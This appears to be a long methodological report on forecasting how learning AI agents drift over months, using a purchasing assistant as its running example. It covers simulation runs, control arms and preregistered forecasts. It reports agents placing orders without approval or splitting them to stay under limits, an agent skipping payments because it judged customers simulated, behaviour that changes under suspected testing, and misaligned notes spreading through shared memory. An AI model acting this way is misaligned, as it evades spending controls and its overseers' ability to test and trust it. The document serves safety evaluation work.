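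The test covered only the final turn of each conversation, in a subset of traffic for which OpenAI had the full state of the code. A compressed run also has to stay consistent over months. An order from week 2 must arrive, appear on an invoice and still be there when the agent looks it up in week 9. For the purchasing assistant, ordinary software is therefore better for the catalogue, the budget and the order book, and a language model is better used only to write free text such as suppliers' emails.

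All dates the agent sees should come from the simulated clock, including those on messages, files and search results. The clock should also trigger whatever depends on time, such as nightly consolidation or a new monthly budget. It can skip idle nights, but it should keep delays the agent has to deal with, such as a two-day wait for a supplier's reply. Moving the clock forward twelve weeks does not by itself make the run equivalent to twelve weeks of use.

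### Memory, probes and maintenance

The agent then works through its sessions in order, with one memory store that carries over between them. The evaluator should not tidy the store, because the run is meant to reveal bad notes, among other things. Saving a copy after every session takes little effort and lets the evaluator trace a change in the agent to the note that caused it.

At each checkpoint the evaluator probes a duplicate of the agent with learning off, then deletes it. The original has no memory of the probes, so the evaluator can reuse them at every checkpoint. Some agents perform worse if they can't take notes during a task. For these, the evaluator can let the duplicate write notes and then discard it after each probe. Checkpoints should be closer together at the start, because Zhao and colleagues found that most of the loss of safety came early. For the purchasing assistant,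 they might come after 0, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 240 sessions.

The developer should schedule maintenance events at known points in some runs and leave them out of otherwise identical ones, as in AgingBench's test of replacement models. These events might include changing the model, shrinking the memory store or raising the spending limit. Runs can also include rarer shocks. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town of AI agents in which experimenters can stage a phishing attack, a sudden shortage or an infrastructure failure. An event's effect may depend on when it happens, since a new model that takes over in week 2 inherits a nearly empty memory store.

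### How many runs, and a control without memory

Each run follows one instance, so the evaluator repeats the run with different seeds to estimate the average across instances and how much they vary. Seeds are the starting numbers that determine a simulation's random choices, such as which user writes next. Adding probes to one run can't replace additional runs. In the earlier case, where instances jump from a 2% rate of unapproved orders to 6%, a thousand probes of one instance after 80 sessions would measure its rate, 2% or 6%, quite precisely but give almost no information about the average. Fifty probes in each of twenty runs would estimate the average to within about 1.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

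The evaluator also has to choose between long runs and many short ones. Suppose the budget covers 2,400 sessions and the chance of a jump is again 1 in 80 per session. Thirty runs of 80 sessions would produce about 19 jumps. Ten runs of 240 sessions would produce fewer than ten, because an instance that has already jumped provides no more information about the jump rate. Short runs therefore estimate that rate better, but they would miss anything that begins later, such as the agent losing old rules when the store reaches its size limit at session 150. A developer who needs a forecast for week 12 needs at least some runs that long, and can add short ones to measure the early changes better.

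Even with many runs, a rise in unapproved orders may not come from memory. Orders may be larger and more urgent in the simulated December, or the model's provider may have changed something during the experiment. To account for this, the evaluator runs a control arm whose agents receive the same sessions but have their memory store restored to its launch state before each one (and their weights too, if the agent learns through them). Suppose the rate of unapproved orders in ordinary sessions rises from 2% to 4.5% in the main arm and from 2% to 3% in the control. Then only 1.5 of the 2.5 percentage points are due to accumulated experience. On the fixed probes, the control's rate should change only by chance, so its scatter shows how much of the main arm's change could be noise. A steady trend in the control's rate would mean that something in the test setup has changed.

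Wiping the memory removes both the content of the notes and their bulk. An extra arm with other text of the same length, like Zhao and colleagues' control, can separate the two. A plan for the purchasing assistant, with 240 sessions in every run, might look like this:

| Arm | Runs | Difference from the main arm | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 20 | None | Total change over the run |
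| Wiped memory | 20 | Store returns to its launch state before each session | How much of the change comes from experience |
| Neutral notes | 10 | Store holds irrelevant text of the same length | Whether the content of the notes matters or only their bulk |
| Maintenance | 10 | A new model takes over at session 120 | How a model change affects an experienced agent |
| Other users | 10 | A different language model plays the managers | How far the result depends on the simulated users |

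### Whether the agent recognises a test

An agent may behave differently if it believes it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was real traffic or a test. It classified 5.12% of their replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones and 98.9% to 100% of those from conventional tests. It relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Probes for the purchasing assistant should therefore look like ordinary orders.

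These rates measure whether a model can identify a test when asked. The researchers also checked how often GPT-5.2's reasoning included unprompted mentions of being in an alignment evaluation. Such mentions appeared in 0.007% of replayed conversations and 0.018% of real ones, but in 26.8% of conversations from a set of tests for scheming, which is the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers do not share.

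Replay does very well on both measures, but it only tests one reply to a real person. A compressed run with simulated managers gives the agent hundreds of sessions in which to notice signs of simulation, such as the absence of typing errors and holidays. In an example Petersson quotes from Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending-machine business, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". Suspicion made misconduct more likely in this case, but an agent that suspects a safety test might be more careful than usual. A developer therefore can't correct for such suspicion by adding a fixed margin to the forecast.

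Memory could make the problem worse. If an agent once writes down that its customers are simulated, it may read that note in every later session, and the run will show a drift that would not occur in service. The evaluator can search the agent's memory for such notes and repeat the recognition test at each checkpoint. If the agent recognizes the simulation more often as the run goes on, the later part of the drift curve is suspect.

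Andon Labs has tried starting from real history instead. It copies a business that an agent has been running, including everything the agent has accumulated, and continues the copy in simulation. Petersson reports that agents seem less aware that they are in a simulation, especially in the first few turns. The method also lets developers repeat a single incident. After a radio station run by Gemini played a Nazi marching song at a listener's request, the company replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. An agent has no such history before launch, but a developer could get a few weeks of it from a small pilot.

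### Simulated and human customers

Simulated users may behave differently from real people even when the agent can't tell them apart. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Simulation* using τ-Bench, a benchmark in which a customer-service agent handles returns and order changes while a language model plays the customer. The agent, GPT-4o in every run, had a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

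The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those where the agent always failed with simulated customers to those where it always succeeded, so its average success rate in simulation was 50% by design. With American participants the average was 45.2%, but at the individual levels the two rates differed by 15 points on average. The agent succeeded 39% of the time with people on tasks where its rate in simulation was 60%, and 31% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation. Part of the 31-point gap is an artefact, because a task that failed five times with a simulated customer might well succeed on a sixth attempt, but this does not explain the drop from 60% to 39%.

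A compressed run could likewise predict the overall rate of unapproved orders about right but be badly wrong about which orders they are. A developer who chose a spending cap from the simulated pattern might then set it at the wrong level.

The gap averaged 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39%) than with speakers of Standard American English (51%). Simulated customers used polite phrases in 39% of their messages and humans in 20%. The researchers also examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with humans. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the simulated conversations and 24% of the human ones, where the customer had more often misunderstood or left out part of the task.

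These differences also affect what a learning agent learns, because the users supply its experience. An assistant that has practised on clear and courteous simulated managers may learn to take requests literally, which would serve it badly with real ones. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated users to be less polite reduced the gap for some groups, so a developer can improve the users a little by changing their instructions. The study covers one fairly old agent in one kind of shop, and the gap may differ in size for newer models.

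Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that such errors multiply. If an evaluation keeps 70% of the valid signal in its choice of tasks, 80% in its simulated users and 75% in its grading, it keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% overall. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, and nobody has measured all three shares for an actual benchmark. Errors can also cancel, as the close averages on τ-Bench show, but forecasters can't rely on this because errors that cancel at launch may not cancel after the agent has changed.

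### From simulated devices to real ones

A simulated tool can also return a result that the real one would not. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same commands in a smart-home simulator and on real lights. All 240 light trials succeeded in the simulator. On the real lights, a camera check a fraction of a second after the command found 42 cases in which the light had not yet responded. There were no failures once the lights had time to settle. The paper also cites an earlier result from the same simulator, where waiting three seconds before checking raised one agent's success rate from 44% to 62%.

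These failures are harmless, but the same thing can happen in purchasing. If a simulated supplier confirms every order immediately, the run won't show what the assistant does when a supplier doesn't reply for two days, and it might order again. The developer should decide when to count an order as a duplicate, and compare the simulated delays with real ones before relying on the result.

Zhan and colleagues also tried a second simulator. It agreed with the first on every case both could handle, and both missed the same physical failures. Agreement between simulators is therefore weak evidence that either is realistic, since they may share the same assumption. Measurements of the real system were more useful. From trials on some devices, the researchers built a table of how often each kind of simulated success failed in reality, and used it to predict failures for a door sensor that switches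 on a lamp. In all eleven sessions, the table predicted failures better than a simpler one that ignored the kind of success. The researchers controlled the lighting with curtains in eight of those sessions, and in seven of the eight, a record of each device's past delays predicted failures even better. All the predictions concern one home. At two other sites with different equipment, the checks on reported and settled states found no failures.

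### From Vending-Bench to Project Vend

Vending-Bench and the shop that followed it come closer to a compressed run, since the agent has to keep a business going for months. It emails suppliers, restocks the machine and sets prices, and its score is the money it has at the end. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished the original simulation with a net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a human running the same business.

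Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, tried the idea in a real office. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop there for about a month, selling real goods to Anthropic's employees. The wholesaler was still simulated. The agent's emails went only to Andon Labs, which played that role without telling the agent. The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, turned down $100 for drinks that cost $15, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Customers repeatedly talked it into discounts, and it began offering discount codes again within days of announcing that it would abolish them.

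Petersson told PYMNTS that models "behave very differently in real life", mainly because human customers could talk to the agent and created situations the simulation had not included. Project Vend is consistent with this, but it was not a controlled comparison. It involved only one shop, which used a newer model and different tools from the simulation, and many of its customers were deliberately trying to make the agent misbehave. The simulation had also produced strange failures. In one run, Claude decided that the business had closed and tried to report its daily fee to the FBI as an unauthorised charge.

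The mistakes in the shop showed what the simulation lacked. Vending-Bench 2 has since added some of those missing features. According to Epoch AI, it includes dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It simulates a year of business and averages each model's score across five runs. Developers can improve a compressed run in the same way after each launch, but they won't have lessons from earlier launches when they test the first agent of a new kind.

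Nobody can repeat a real deployment under the same conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about $6,000 running the Stockholm café before Andon Labs replaced it with GPT-5.5, which appeared to do better. But Gemini had managed the opening weeks, when press coverage brought unusual demand, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the model.

### What one run per condition leaves open

Emergence World shows how easy it is to read too much into long simulations. Akkil and colleagues set up five towns of ten agents each and ran them for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mix of models. Every town had the same roles and rules, which forbade theft, violence and arson. All ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents survived without committing a crime. The Grok 4.1 Fast town died out within four days, after 183 crimes by Emergence AI's own count in *EMERGENCE WORLD*. Three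 of the ten agents in the mixed town survived.

The researchers ran each setup several times and say that the broad outcome was the same each time, although the numbers varied. But they report only one "representative" run per town and do not give the number of runs or the spread of results. They say the results do not support a ranking of the models, but Fortune (2026) presented the results as the different worlds that the models build. In Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the computer scientist Adrian Kosowski warns against "overinterpreting single runs".

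In the mixed town, two agents, both running on Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 violations the paper counts. The ten agents influenced one another, so the run is closer to one observation than to ten, and another run might not have produced such a pair. The paper also reports that agents running on Grok broke rules in 0.4% of their actions in the mixed town and 4.6% in the all-Grok town, and suggests that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. That may be true, but the evidence depends on three Grok agents in one published run.

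The runs also don't establish drift. In the Gemini town, the total number of crimes rose in a nearly straight line, so the daily rate hardly changed. In the mixed town, the total rose quickly and then levelled off, which the paper suggests may show restraint. But according to Emergence AI, the total levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, which left fewer agents to commit crimes. None of the five towns had a control town that was identical except that its agents lost their memories each day, so even a rising crime rate could have come from scarcer resources instead of accumulated experience.

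Repeating the compressed run gives a tighter estimate of the chance of collapse. If a single run ends in collapse, the lower bound on that chance, at 95% confidence, is only 5%. The bound rises to 55% if five out of five runs collapse, and to 86% if twenty out of twenty do. The number of runs also limits how narrow a range the developer can justify registering for a drift forecast.

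## Converting laboratory time into calendar time

The compressed run measures drift over laboratory sessions, but a forecast needs a calendar date. The acceleration factor converts laboratory sessions into calendar time. Manufacturers have used such factors for decades because they often can't wait for a product to wear out. For example, the builders of a communications satellite may have only eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) describes how engineers make this conversion, and many of the difficulties also apply to AI agents.

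### More use or more stress

One method is to use the product more often. A certain washing-machine bearing has a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week it ages 14 times as fast, and the median life falls to about ten months. The calculation assumes that the bearing survives the same number of loads however quickly they follow one another, a condition called reciprocity. Reciprocity doesn't always hold. A toaster has to cool between uses, or the heat will change how many uses it survives. Some parts of copying machines last for more copies when the machine prints faster, and some products deteriorate even when unused. Engineers can check for such effects by testing at two or more rates of use.

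*On Software Ageing Indicators in OpenStack* (2024) applies the method to software. The researchers sent requests to a cloud-computing platform at a higher intensity than normal, so that its memory use and response time would show signs of ageing sooner.

The other method is to raise the stress on the product, most often by heating it. Svante Arrhenius found the standard formula for the effect of heat on a chemical reaction in the late nineteenth century:

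speed = γ × exp(−E / kT)

T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, while γ and E depend on the material. E, the activation energy, determines how strongly heat speeds up the reaction. Dividing the speed at the test temperature by the speed at the normal temperature gives the acceleration factor:

AF = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Escobar and Meeker apply this to a glued electrical component designed for 50 °C and tested at 120 °C. The factor is 12.9 if E is 0.4 electronvolts, 24.5 if it is 0.5 and 46.4 if it is 0.6. A thousand hours in the oven could represent a year and a half of normal use or more than five years, and engineers can't tell which from a test at 120 °C alone. They need to get E from chemistry, from tests at several temperatures or from long experience with similar products.

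Engineers also need to confirm that heat speeds up the same process that causes failures in normal use. In one test of light-emitting diodes, the highest temperature and current set off a new kind of failure. Including those results produced physically impossible estimates of how long the diodes would last in normal use. Even without a new kind of failure, a single factor can't convert test time into calendar time if two reactions contribute to the damage and respond differently to heat. A curve can fit all the test data and still give nonsense for untested conditions, so extrapolation needs a model of the mechanism.

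A compressed run mainly speeds up use. An evaluator can also raise the stress, for example by using managers who approve everything or a very small memory store, but there is no equivalent of the Arrhenius formula for converting the result into weeks of ordinary work. Shao and colleagues' hand-written memories are an extreme case of this. Manufacturers run similar tests to find weaknesses in a design, but Escobar and Meeker consider it very risky to predict behavior in normal use from such tests. They mention an expensive effort to remove a failure that would never have occurred outside the laboratory.

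### What to count

The natural unit of time for the washing-machine bearing is a load of laundry. For an agent, the unit could be a session, a token of stored text, a consolidation, a piece of feedback or a day. A compressed run changes the proportions between these, so the acceleration factor depends on which unit is used.

Sessions are the easiest to count, but the number of times an agent consolidates its memory can matter more. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without memory, and had it distil lessons from the correct solutions. When it updated its memory after every puzzle, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles after ten rounds. When it processed all 19 solutions together, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds. Both versions had the same experience, so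 counting puzzles would not have predicted the difference. Counting updates may not be enough either, because 50 updates did no harm when each drew on the whole set.

Other designs lose much less with each consolidation. In *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026), a system consolidated the same conversations 20 times in a row instead of the usual two or three, and its recall of rare facts and accuracy in answering questions fell by only about 12% to 13%. The effect of consolidation frequency can also depend on the task. In *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), an agent doing simulated science experiments performed best when it consolidated every ten sessions, and worse when it did so after every session or every 20. The schedule made less difference for simulated household tasks.

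Something similar happens within a single long task. When the context window is nearly full, the software around the agent has it summarise its work and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied this in coding agents that had to follow three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing from the summary after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. (A missing rule is not necessarily a broken one, and a rule in the agent's permanent instructions would survive, because the software restores those each time.)

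How often compaction happens depends on the token limit. With a limit of 160,000 tokens, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run, but with a limit of 380,000 they averaged 0.7 to 2. A laboratory that lowers the limit to save money could therefore make an agent lose rules sooner, even over the same number of sessions. For the two models with the largest context windows whose results were informative, task scores hardly changed with the limit, so an agent's competence and its memory for rules can change at different rates.

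The memory failures in AgingBench suggest further quantities against which to measure an agent's change. Zhu and colleagues found that when designs extract facts from each session, most losses occur as the facts are written to memory, while designs that keep rewriting a limited store continue to lose facts as the history grows. Crowding depends on the number of similar entries, errors with old values depend on the number of revisions, and habits like the customer-service agent's refunds depend on feedback. A developer who forecasts several behaviours may need a separate acceleration factor for each.

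Errors in converting laboratory time into calendar time matter most when a performance curve changes direction. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, agents managed their own memories over 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy on the test puzzles was 40% without a memory. With one, it peaked at 58% and then fell to 48%. A developer who underestimates how quickly an agent moves along such a curve could forecast an improvement for a date when the agent is already getting worse.

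### The purchasing assistant's clocks

In service, the purchasing assistant handles 20 sessions a week and consolidates its memory every night. In the laboratory it went through 240 sessions in two days, with a consolidation every 20 sessions, or twelve in total. The rise in its rate of unapproved orders has the same form as an equation that Escobar and Meeker give for chemical degradation:

damage = ceiling × (1 − exp(−speed × AF × time))

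In this equation, a change of conditions stretches or compresses the time axis but doesn't move the ceiling. A developer who applies a single acceleration factor to the assistant makes the same assumption. For example, the developer assumes that more frequent consolidation may bring the assistant to the 6% ceiling sooner but won't raise the ceiling.

If sessions drive the drift, a week in service corresponds to 20 laboratory sessions. If consolidations drive it, the first week's seven nightly consolidations correspond to 140 laboratory sessions, because there were 20 laboratory sessions for each consolidation. The assistant might instead learn only from over-limit orders. In that case, if every laboratory session included such an order but only half of real sessions do, a week corresponds to ten laboratory sessions.

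| What drives the drift | Count in the laboratory run | Count per week in service | Service time the run represents | Acceleration factor | Forecast for week 1 | Forecast for week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 240 | 20 | 12 weeks | 42 | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| Consolidations | 12 | 7 | 12 days | 6 | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Over-limit orders | 240 | 10 | 24 weeks | 84 | 2.5% | 5.1% |

The same two days in the laboratory could represent 12 days of service or almost half a year. The engineer R. A. Evans, quoted by Escobar and Meeker, thought acceleration factors of 10 were reasonable but warned that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". Evans was writing about physical products, and a factor of 42 isn't absurd for software that can work around the clock, but justifying it requires evidence that sessions are the right thing to count.

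Counting sessions and counting consolidations give nearly the same forecast for week 12, because by then both curves are close to the ceiling. A developer who checks only in week 12 could therefore be right with the wrong clock. The gap between the two forecasts is widest about nine days after launch, at 2.5 percentage points. Around the end of week 1, some 700 over-limit orders would be enough to tell 2.9% from 5.3%, with a 5% risk of error either way, and 70 instances handle that many in a week. Telling 5.8% from 6.0% in week 12 would take about 150,000. (Both figures treat orders as independent. If some instances have jumped to a higher rate and others haven't, the developer needs more instances.)

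The developer can also investigate before launch whether sessions or consolidations are the better clock. The overall shape of the original run can't show this, because sessions and consolidations rose in fixed proportion. If each accounts for half the movement along the curve, the laboratory result looks the same, but the forecast for week 1 becomes 4.5%. Extra runs with a consolidation every five sessions would help distinguish their effects. The developer can plot the old and new curves against sessions, then against consolidations, and see which count makes the curves match. Probes shortly before the first consolidation also help, because if the rate has already risen by then, consolidation alone can't explain the change.

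A better solution is to use the same ratio of consolidations to sessions in the laboratory as in service. Twenty sessions and seven consolidations a week come to about one consolidation for every three sessions, so a run of 240 sessions would include about 80 consolidations. Both clocks would then give almost the same forecast. This costs more, but it also covers more of the assistant's time in service. The current laboratory run has only twelve consolidations, which the real assistant goes through in twelve days. The forecast of 6.0% for week 12 therefore assumes that nothing new will happen in the following 72 consolidations, and Zhang and colleagues' results make that assumption risky.

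### Events that keep calendar time

Some causes of drift don't happen any sooner when the agent runs more sessions per day. Managers may read requests carefully in the first month and barely glance at them in the third. Suppliers change their prices, experienced staff leave, and a news story about fraud may make the finance department stricter. The model's provider releases updates on its own schedule.

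Memory can also go out of date while the agent is idle. If the agent notes a supplier's price just before a three-week holiday, the note is three weeks old when work resumes, even though the agent has handled no sessions.

The evaluator can put such events on the simulated calendar, but has to assume when they will happen and how strongly people will react. Price changes are fairly easy to schedule, because past records show how often they occur. It is harder to say how quickly managers will come to trust the assistant. That may depend on how many weeks they have used it, how many orders they have checked or how recently it made an embarrassing mistake.

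Escobar and Meeker describe a similar difficulty with chemical reactions that run side by side at different speeds. They say engineers generally need an adequate model of each important step, and can sometimes measure the steps separately. The purchasing assistant's developer could do the same, using a small pilot to measure how managers' attention changes from week to week, and laboratory runs with more or less attentive managers to measure how the assistant responds. The combined forecast would still depend on the pilot's managers being typical.

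### Memories without a real history

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* raises a more basic objection to testing agents with artificial memories. An AI instance that wants lasting influence has a reason to leave notes that give later instances the same aim. Such notes could spread through a long-term memory even if very few instances wrote them at first. In the essay's example, an AI objects to how its developer treats AI systems and occasionally writes a note about it for future instances. Over a long deployment, the memory's contents would depend on which notes earlier instances had chosen to keep and repeat. Testers may be able to write a memory store of the same size, but they can't reproduce the long series of choices that shaped a real one.

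*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* applies this argument to agents with months of accumulated memory. It adds that even if synthetic memories were good enough, they would make testing more expensive.

The objection is strongest against memories that testers write themselves. In a compressed run, the agent writes its own notes and builds on them, so its memory has a short history. The run is still likely to miss chains of events that begin with a rare one. Suppose that an instance writes a dangerous note once in 100,000 sessions. Twenty runs of 240 sessions have less than a 5% chance of including one, while a thousand deployed instances would write two or three in twelve weeks. If all instances share a memory store, a single note could reach all of them. Compressed runs are much less likely to miss the purchasing assistant's approval habit, because it develops from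 everyday events.

Redwood Research calls the risk speculative and says there are no clear examples of it yet. It suggests that developers could have the AI help create memory stores that already contain harmful notes, then test whether the notes spread. Such a test would support only a conditional forecast. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is cautiously optimistic that audits without simulated memories will suffice for agents that store what they learn as text and can't drift too far from the version developers tested. The objection is much harder to answer for agents that learn through their weights and have no such limit on drift.

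### Small differences and several end states

Even if the laboratory reproduced all the conditions of deployment, chaos could still limit how far ahead a forecast can reach. In a chaotic system, the gap between two nearly identical states grows exponentially until it is about as large as the system allows:

gap = initial gap × exp(λ × time)

λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. If the gap doubles every week, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the useful forecast by about three weeks. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this behaviour plausible in learning agents because memory and weight updates are complicated nonlinear processes. Systems with random steps can also amplify small differences.

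Agents diverge in detail. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, had coding agents attempt each of 500 software problems ten times under identical settings. Attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few per cent of their text. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where a model should in theory produce the same text each time. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems in an average run. Given five attempts at each problem, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

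The overall scores were much steadier. For each agent and setting, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, roughly what chance would produce if successes on different problems were independent. An agent's average score can therefore be fairly predictable even when its result on a single task is not. But these agents started each problem afresh and never compacted their history. In an agent with memory, a difference in the first session can affect every later one, so the averages may be less stable too. Bjarnason and colleagues left the effect of compaction to future work.

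A learning agent may also have several stable end states, or attractors, and the purchasing assistant could have two. If nobody objects when it first places an order without asking, it may write notes in favour of going ahead, place more such orders and meet few complaints. If a manager complains early on, it may write that it must always ask, and never find out that other managers wouldn't have minded. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that random events can push a system out of a weakly stable state, but that users' feedback can also make the state harder to leave. An agent can have several attractors without being chaotic, because two instances that start close together may reliably end up in the same state while a third ends up in a different one.

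Compressed runs reveal only the end states they happen to reach. If 20 runs all settle near one rate, up to 14% of instances could still settle elsewhere, by the same calculation as for the chance of collapse. Reducing that figure to 1% would take about 300 runs. Even then, an attacker could search for a series of requests that leads to a worse end state, and the agent might stay there after the attack stops.

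### Shorter horizons and more predictable agents

Many runs with different seeds can at least show how much small differences grow in the laboratory. The evaluator can copy an instance, change one note in the copy and continue both versions many times. If after five weeks the two versions differ as much as unrelated instances do, a forecast for a particular instance is of little use beyond that point. The developer can then forecast four weeks ahead, copy the memories of live instances at the end of that period and start a new compressed run from those copies. This gives less warning at launch, but each new forecast starts from a real history.

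A forecast of the distribution over all instances may remain useful for longer than forecasts for individual instances. The developer might not know which instances will stop asking for approval, but could still predict that about a fifth of them will. Some random systems approach the same long-run distribution wherever they start. Pacchiardi and colleagues caution that this doesn't describe their behaviour over a limited period, so a developer can't assume that the distribution will have settled by week 12.

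Developers can also build agents that are easier to forecast. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest using contractive updates, which bring slightly different states closer together. They also suggest stopping an agent from accumulating experience beyond the period over which forecasts are reliable, and pausing or reversing its learning when monitoring shows that it has become harder to predict. Nobody yet knows whether a general-purpose agent can avoid both chaos and multiple end states, and the researchers acknowledge that adopting such designs would be voluntary.

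Zhang and colleagues' results suggest a simpler change, which is to keep raw records instead of consolidating them into lessons. Agents that could choose kept the records by default and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate. Agents that couldn't consolidate did as well as those that could choose. A purchasing assistant that kept only raw records would have no consolidation schedule to account for, but its store would keep growing, and it could retrieve similar entries instead of the right one.

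Wiping the memory every four weeks would limit both the drift and the period that the developer has to forecast, but the assistant would also lose anything useful it had learned. Wiping helps more if sessions drive the drift, reducing the average rate of unapproved orders over the first twelve weeks from 4.7% to 3.5%. If consolidations drive it, the average falls only from 5.8% to 5.4%, because the rate returns nearly to its ceiling within two weeks of each wipe.

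## Writing and freezing the forecast

Once the developer has a curve and a way to convert sessions into weeks, it has to write the forecast precisely enough that a stranger could score it from the logs. A forecast of "about 6% unapproved orders by the third month" is too loose, because the developer could choose among several defensible ways to score it after seeing the logs. Choices like these can reverse a result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, in which a number seen first pulls later estimates towards it. The test had 2,430 defensible configurations, which differed in model, prompt, question and handling of outliers. Some showed strong anchoring, some none and some the reverse.

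### What the entry has to fix

Vaccaro's template for registering such experiments includes the exact model version and the full text of the prompts, because small changes in wording can change behaviour. It also includes the date of access, since providers sometimes alter a model without renaming it. A drift forecast needs the memory settings in the same detail, including the store's size limit, the consolidation schedule and how many notes the agent retrieves at a time.

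The developer also has to define which instances count. Customers whose assistants overspend may cancel, leaving mostly well-behaved instances by week 12 and making the rate look better than it should. One remedy is to include the last full week of orders from any instance that closes early.

The definition of the behaviour has to cover borderline cases. A manager may approve an order an hour after the assistant placed it, or the assistant may split a large order into two that each fall below the limit. If a language model grades such cases, the developer should register the model's version, its prompt and a rule for cases it refuses to grade.

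Even "week 1" is ambiguous. The forecast rate is 2.9% at the end of the first week but averages 2.5% over that week, because it is still rising. A developer who registered 2.9% and then measured the rate across all the first week's orders would be off by 0.4 percentage points even if the forecast curve were exactly right.

The forecast should be a distribution, because a single figure of 5.8% gives no way to judge whether an observed 5% is a miss. If the launch covers 200 instances that together place about 2,000 over-limit orders a week, chance alone could move a true rate of 5.8% by a percentage point either way, so the interval can't be narrower than that. The interval should also reflect doubts about the clock, so for week 1 it should include 5.3%, the estimate from counting consolidations.

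The entry should also include the baseline forecasts and the scoring rule, so that the developer can't choose a weak baseline later. Williams and colleagues registered two baselines for GPT-5.4. One was that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, and the other was an estimate from OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts. For the purchasing assistant, one baseline is a constant 2%. Another could be the staff's own guess, which the developer collects before the compressed run, because the run added little if that guess scores as well as the forecast.

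Williams and colleagues also forecast that no kind of misbehaviour that was not on their list would be common. An automated audit would search a sample of real conversations, and a rubric would determine whether a finding was new. They assumed the audit would catch anything that occurred at least ten times in the sample. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour with a rate of 0.003% would occur about 20 times on average, so it would very probably occur at least ten times. The forecast doesn't cover behaviours rarer than that.

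The same calculation for the purchasing assistant's 48,000 sessions over twelve weeks gives a threshold of 0.04%. But this assumes sessions are independent, when one instance that has written a bad habit into its memory could produce all 20 cases. Counting affected instances is safer, but a behaviour then has to reach roughly 10% of the 200 instances before the developer can rely on the audit to find it.

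Vaccaro's template also includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand, since they could try many and register only what worked. This is less of a risk for a drift forecast, because nobody can fit a forecast to an outcome that doesn't exist yet. Earlier attempts are still worth reporting, because they affect the forecast's uncertainty. If five versions of the compressed run gave estimates from 3% to 9%, the interval should be wider than any one of them suggests. The list of behaviours should also have an earlier date than the numbers, to show that the developer chose it before the run. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, includes a similar question about whether a public registration came before the evaluation was built.

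### A sample entry

The medians below come from the session clock. The intervals, and the other figures that the curve doesn't supply, are illustrative.

| Checkpoint | Median | 50% interval | 90% interval | Baseline: no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 2.9% | 2.5–3.7% | 2.0–5.5% | 2% |
| Week 4 | 4.5% | 3.8–5.4% | 2.8–7.0% | 2% |
| Week 12 | 5.8% | 4.9–6.6% | 3.4–9.0% | 2% |

| Field | Content |
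|---|---|
| Agent | Exact model version, with instructions, tool list and memory software attached |
| Memory | Empty at launch, consolidation every night, other settings in an attached file |
| Instances | The first 200 customer instances, each timed from its own first day; one that closes early keeps its last full week of orders |
| Behaviour | Share of over-limit orders that reach a supplier before the log shows a manager's approval; orders to one supplier on one day count as one order |
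| Grader | A program reads the log; two reviewers who don't know the forecast settle unclear cases, and a third breaks ties |
| Checkpoints | Days 4–10, 25–31 and 81–87 |
| Forecast by use | 2% + 4% × (1 − exp(−n/80)), where n is the number of sessions an instance has actually handled, averaged over instances |
| Spread | At week 4, 37% of instances (20–55%) have a rate below 3%, measured with 1,000 probes of a copy of each |
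| Companion forecast | Needless requests for approval fall from 10% of small orders at launch to 7% (4–11%) at week 12 |
| Second baseline | Staff's median guess before the compressed run: 3% at every checkpoint |
| Scoring | One named rule, with its code attached, for the forecast and both baselines |
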